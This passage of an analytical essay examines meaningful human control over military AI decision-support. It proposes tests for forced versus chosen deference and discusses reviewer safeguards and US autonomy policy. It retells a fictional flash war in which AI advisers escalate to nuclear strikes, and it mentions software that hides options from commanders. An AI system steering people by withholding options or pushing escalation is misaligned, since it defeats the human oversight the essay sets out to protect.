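The American text of 2022 covers "informing" the president, which should include the work of a watch officer like Petrov, but the Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could replace its watch officers with software and still comply with that statement as long as a person gave the final order, even if that person had seven minutes and no information except the software's assessment. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, one of the experts behind the September proposals, wants the two governments to agree on what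 "meaningful human control" requires, so that they can't use the same term for very different amounts of automation.

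## Decide whether deference is forced or chosen, and place the safeguard

A useful definition of human control would have to cover whether the person in charge had a real chance to disagree with the machine. Four questions show whether she did:

1. Is the time available shorter than the review time?
2. Could a person have made the choice earlier?
3. Could somebody move the deadline at an acceptable cost?
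4. Could more people share the review?

Deference is forced only if the first answer is yes and the other three are no. Otherwise somebody chose it, though perhaps not the officer on duty. For example, a ministry that cuts a headquarters from thirty reviewers to three has chosen deference for everyone who works there.

Chosen deference can still be sensible. A commander with an afternoon to decide may follow the software because its plans have turned out better than her staff's. To justify that choice, she needs evidence about the quality of the plans, which the speed of missiles doesn't provide.

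For automatic weapons, the second question usually matters most. When Phalanx fires, nobody has time to review the shot, but the captain decided earlier, with time to think, which shots to allow.

### Ten minutes to move a brigade

Suppose an AI system at a division headquarters recommends moving a brigade through a mountain pass, and the screen shows that the recommendation expires in ten minutes. The general's staff would need 45 minutes to check whether the enemy is really heading for the pass, whether the road can bear tanks, and what the brigade would leave undefended. It looks as if she must accept the recommendation unchecked or lose the chance.

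But the enemy needs six hours to close the pass, and the brigade needs four to pack up and drive through:

6 − 4 = 2 hours

She has two hours to decide, so the answer to the first question is no, and nothing forces her to defer. The ten minutes may be only a setting. Perhaps the software recalculates every ten minutes and deletes its old recommendations.

The other three questions still matter because answering them can give her more time. At last night's planning meeting, she could have told the brigade to move if enemy tanks passed a certain crossroads. Changing the software's timer has no drawback. Delaying the enemy is harder. Engineers might gain two hours by blowing up a bridge on the enemy's road, but the division may want that bridge later. Three officers could check the enemy, the road and the gap in the defences at the same time, finishing in 20 minutes instead of 45.

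Now suppose the brigade needs five hours and 50 minutes to get through. The general then really does have only ten minutes to decide, which is too short even for a shared review. If there is no bridge to blow up, and the enemy came from a direction nobody had planned for, she can follow the recommendation only by deferring. She is short of time because a brigade is slow to move, and the weapons on either side are no faster than before.

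She can still refuse and leave the brigade where it is. Say that a correct recommendation is worth 10 to the division and a wrong one costs 50, because the brigade leaves a gap. If the software is right 90 per cent of the time, accepting gains

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

on average. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, accepting loses 2. Nobody can work out the software's record in ten minutes, but her staff could have done it in peacetime and agreed with her which kinds of recommendation to accept unread. The answer to the second question would then have been yes.

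### A flash war with people in the loop

The general can find out where a timer comes from, but a deadline that rests on a machine's estimate of the enemy's intentions is much harder to check. In *The Machine Beneath* (2018), Price, Walker and Wiley, three American officers, built a fictional war around this problem. They imagined that by 2024 the United States and China would each have an AI system that advised leaders on strategy, EARS for the United States and AMAS for China. Neither system could fire a weapon, but China had let AMAS start preparations by itself in logistics, cyber operations, space and energy.

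| Time | Event in the story |
|---|---|
| 04:35 | A Vietnamese fishing boat collides with a Chinese ship, which sinks with secret weapons on board |
| 04:47 | EARS reports Chinese cyber intrusions, satellites manoeuvring and power rising at railgun sites |
| 05:00 | American headquarters and the White House discuss a response |
| 05:05 | AMAS reports heavier communications between Washington and the Pacific |
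| 05:15 | US leaders order a show of force, as EARS recommends |
| 05:20 | Chinese leaders order a limited first strike, as AMAS recommends |
| 7 seconds later | EARS warns that missiles will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike |
| 06:24 | The fighting is over and millions are dead |

The war starts because each system treats the other side's precautions as signs of an attack. AMAS's automatic preparations trigger a warning from EARS. The Americans then discuss what to do, and AMAS counts the extra communications traffic as a warning sign, so even taking time to deliberate makes matters worse. People approve every attack, but they can't see how the systems reached their conclusions, and the developers can't reconstruct it later.

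By the four questions, the Chinese leaders weren't forced to defer at 05:20. They believed an American attack could begin at any moment, but none was coming, and the system that recommended the strike had also given them the deadline. The American decision is harder to classify. The 73-second limit was real for protecting the bases in the Philippines, but a nuclear reply could have come later.

The story shows only that such a war is conceivable. Its coincidences are all invented, including a demonstration in China that passes ten million mentions on social media four minutes after the collision. Its account of how leaders come to trust such a system is more believable, because it has a precedent in finance. The investment firm Man Group at first quarantined an AI trading system because its engineers couldn't explain the trades. The firm adopted the system after test runs made steady profits,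 and explanations played little part in the decision.

A commander can protect herself by getting the deadline from a source other than the software that makes the recommendation. In the brigade case, a scout or a drone crew could confirm how far away the enemy column is.

### Johnson's objection

To answer the four questions, somebody must be able to tell where the machine's work ends and the commander's begins. Johnson doubts that anyone can, which is one reason he thinks armies can't contain AI's effects by using it only for tactical tasks.

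Armed forces often say that the machine will predict and the person will judge, but Johnson expects the line between the two roles to blur. People under stress rely on software instead of their own judgment and may come to see it as an authority, and fear of a rival moving first pushes whole organisations the same way. He cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argues that a system has power over people if it chooses what they see without disclosing what it left out. The general might have two hours and a diligent staff, but if the software never showed her a safer road to the east, they would spend that time checking the pass.

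Johnson's second reason comes from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents. Perrow called a system complex if its parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled if one failure quickly causes the next. Handling complexity takes people on the spot who can improvise, but tight coupling requires swift central control, and an organisation struggles to provide both. Johnson thinks battlefield AI will be complex and tightly coupled, so a small tactical error could spread far before anyone caught it.

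He also expects AI to disturb the relations between ranks. A general who can watch every squad on a screen will be tempted to direct the squads himself. Junior officers will get less practice at directing them, and they will need that practice when the enemy jams the link to headquarters. A junior leader in a hurry may also change an algorithm's settings without permission, or answer a cyber attack in a way that contradicts the government's aims.

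These are good reasons to expect tactical errors to have strategic consequences. The school at Minab was one target on a list of more than 1,000, and UN investigators were still dealing with the strike six months later. But those six months also show the limit of the objection, because a tactical mistake can create a strategic problem that doesn't have to be solved at tactical speed. The levels of war are still useful for judging how much time a decision has, but they are a poor guide to how much damage it can do, so being "only tactical" doesn't make an AI system safe.

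The blurred line is a more serious problem for the test, because a commander could pass all four questions and still be deferring without knowing it. To catch this, a headquarters could have one officer review the options the software discarded, or draft one plan without the software. Either would take staff time.

Johnson argues mostly from theories of organisations and chaos, and calls the exercise speculative. He also gets one example wrong, writing that Petrov overrode a machine's launch directive when the Soviet system had only reported missiles. None of this supports handing command to AI, as Johnson concludes that human judgment will matter more at every rank.

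### Delegating out of fear

A government may hand decisions to AI even if it would rather not. Lohn suggests that fear of an adversary's use of AI may speed up the adoption of AI in operational and strategic decisions more than any advance in its capabilities. He thinks the pace at those levels depends mainly on brazenness and willingness to delegate.

A small game shows how this could happen. The numbers are what each outcome is worth to a government that prefers to keep people in charge:

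| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival delegates to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps people in charge | 10 | 0 |
| Government delegates to AI | 7 | 4 |

If the rival delegates with probability p, keeping people in charge is better as long as

10(1 − p) > 7(1 − p) + 4p

which holds when p is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. A rumour that raises the government's estimate from 30 to 50 per cent is therefore enough to make it delegate, even if the software hasn't improved at all. The rival may hear of this and do the same.

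The government can make itself harder to frighten by dispersing its forces and letting junior commanders act when headquarters is slow. Being the slower side might then be worth 3 instead of 0, which would raise the threshold to 75 per cent.

Lohn was writing about cyber operations and offers no data, but his suggestion fits the US military's revised targeting doctrine. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, the doctrine was revised in April and now says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

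Fear of a rival is relevant to the third question because the consequences of waiting depend on what the rival does. A rival can shorten a deadline if its headquarters actually issues orders sooner, but it hasn't yet done so if it has only bought the software. A government that says it was forced to delegate should be able to name the decision it now has less time to make.

### Whether AI is suited to command

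Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, argue that AI is a poor commander however much time there is, because war demands abduction and machine learning offers only induction. Induction means generalising from past cases. If bridging equipment near a river has usually meant that the enemy was about to cross, it probably means that now. Abduction means finding the best explanation for an odd set of facts. If the equipment has arrived without any fuel lorries, perhaps the enemy wants it to be seen and plans to cross elsewhere. Hunter and Bowen argue that more data or computing power can't turn induction into abduction.

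If they are right, deferring to AI is a mistake in tactics as well as in strategy. But how a program learned doesn't determine what it can do. A model trained on thousands of accounts of deception might well suggest the feint, and only testing can show how often it would. In the US Air Force's experiment of September 2025, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, which is evidence against their view for small tactical problems with tidy data. Nobody has published a comparable test for campaigns.

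In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) makes a less absolute argument. He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, and says that AI automates prediction. Software might estimate that a brigade will lose 50 soldiers in a pass, but somebody still has to decide whether the pass is worth those losses. As prediction gets easier, good data and good judgment become more valuable, so Lindsay expects armies that use more AI to depend more on people.

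He then goes through eight conditions under which machine learning works well, drawn up by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include clear goals, plenty of past examples and a situation that doesn't change quickly. War seldom meets these conditions. The need for a slowly changing situation is awkward for anyone who believes in machine-speed war, because if AI makes war change faster, its training goes out of date sooner.

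Lindsay also recalls David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel on President Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas objected that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions. Programmers normally make military software reliable by repairing it in the field, and a missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave them no time. His point applies to forced deference generally. Where an emergency is both rare and very short, people have the least time to check the software and have had the fewest chances to correct it. (Phalanx is in a better position, because a navy can fire practice missiles at it.)

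Lindsay joked that war at machine speed is ten years away "and it always will be." That looks too pessimistic after the Iran campaign, in which software ranked targets for a thousand strikes a day. The failure at Minab fits his account better, because the fast targeting relied on years-old data about the school. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), which draws on interviews in Britain, also supports his account. It predicts that AI will change how command posts work, and lists legal accountability and the technology's limits among the obstacles.

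### Where to put the safeguards

For automatic weapons, a safeguard has to work before the shooting starts. Commanders can limit where a weapon may fire, for how long, at what targets, and how many times. Price and colleagues describe a system that protects American bases from rockets and mortar shells and checks where friendly aircraft are before it fires. The Navy's Mk 48 torpedo has looser limits. The crew enter a search area, but if the torpedo finds a ship other than the intended target inside it, it may home in and sink that ship without the crew's approval.

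Such limits let some real threats through. If a battery may fire 16 interceptors before it needs new permission, an enemy who learns the number can send 20 missiles, and the last four may arrive while an officer is still deciding whether to allow more firing. A navy can keep the limits secret and change them often. It can also set them low near civilian air routes and high in the open ocean, where there is less to hit by mistake.

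In targeting, the safeguard is to have enough reviewers, who cost little compared with the aircraft, and to cap strikes at the number of targets they can review. Ten reviewers on duty around the clock, each taking half an hour per target, can examine 480 targets a day. With strikes capped at 480 a day, a list of 1,000 takes just over two days. By the second and third days, ships may have left port and crews may have scattered. Planners can reduce this risk by reviewing fixed targets before the war and keeping a few reviewers free for mobile launchers.

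A commander who wants more strikes may also be tempted to cheat by cutting the review from 30 minutes to three, which raises the cap to 4,800 without adding reviewers. Inspectors would have to add known errors to the list and check whether the reviewers still caught them.

Undisturbed time is scarce at headquarters. An army could forbid anyone to act on an AI system's operational recommendation until the review time has passed, unless an officer records an earlier deadline and a source for it other than the software. For the brigade, this would use up 45 minutes of a two-hour margin. Sometimes the delay would do more harm, because 45 minutes can be long enough for the enemy to dig in. An opponent who learns that a headquarters always waits an hour can also plan around that delay. So commanders need to be able to waive the rule, and somebody should count the waivers, because a rule waived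 nine times out of ten protects very little.

Governments need protected time most when both sides are alarmed. Price and colleagues propose communication protocols that automatically delay each escalating step, and advisory software that recommends talking to the adversary. In their story, a call at 05:05 might have explained the traffic that AMAS had detected. The new US-China channel for AI incidents could carry such a call if it covered military systems. But a delay helps only if a government can safely wait, which in a nuclear crisis depends on its launch policy and on whether its forces would survive an attack.

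They also suggest a possible ban on AI systems that even recommend a strategic attack. Leaders might then think about the attack for themselves, but they would lose any good advice the system could give, and no country could easily verify that a rival had complied.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers the first of these levels and largely does not address the others. The Pentagon issued it in 2012, and as of March 2026 its most recent update was in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

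The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. Since 2012 the directive has called for "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force. That phrase sets no minimum time for judgment and doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that commanders and operators must use such weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Certain senior officials oversee the development, testing and fielding of autonomous weapons, with some exceptions, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

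The program that recommends moving the brigade isn't a weapon system, so the directive almost certainly doesn't apply to it. Maven is a harder case because its output leads to strikes, even though it doesn't fire anything. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the military should treat the software behind the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. It adds that this would require a new definition, which implies that the current one excludes such software. As early as 2018, Price and colleagues wanted the directive to cover strategic AI. The law of war still applies to any strike that a decision-support system recommends, but it doesn't specify how long a review must take.

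The 2023 text of the directive may change. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it, and CSIS notes that the memorandum also requires a review every year after that. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon to use it to tighten the definitions. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had already asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how he would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed the judgment of commanders and operators. Anyone who cites the directive should therefore check the date of the version they are using.

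The revised targeting doctrine bears more directly on decision-support systems. NDTV reports that it foresees a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says that relying on AI alone would require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Under the doctrine's arrangement, the person would instead be on the loop and would need enough time to intervene. If the software orders a strike and the aircraft needs eight minutes to reach the target, a person who takes ten minutes to review the order will finish too late to stop the strike.
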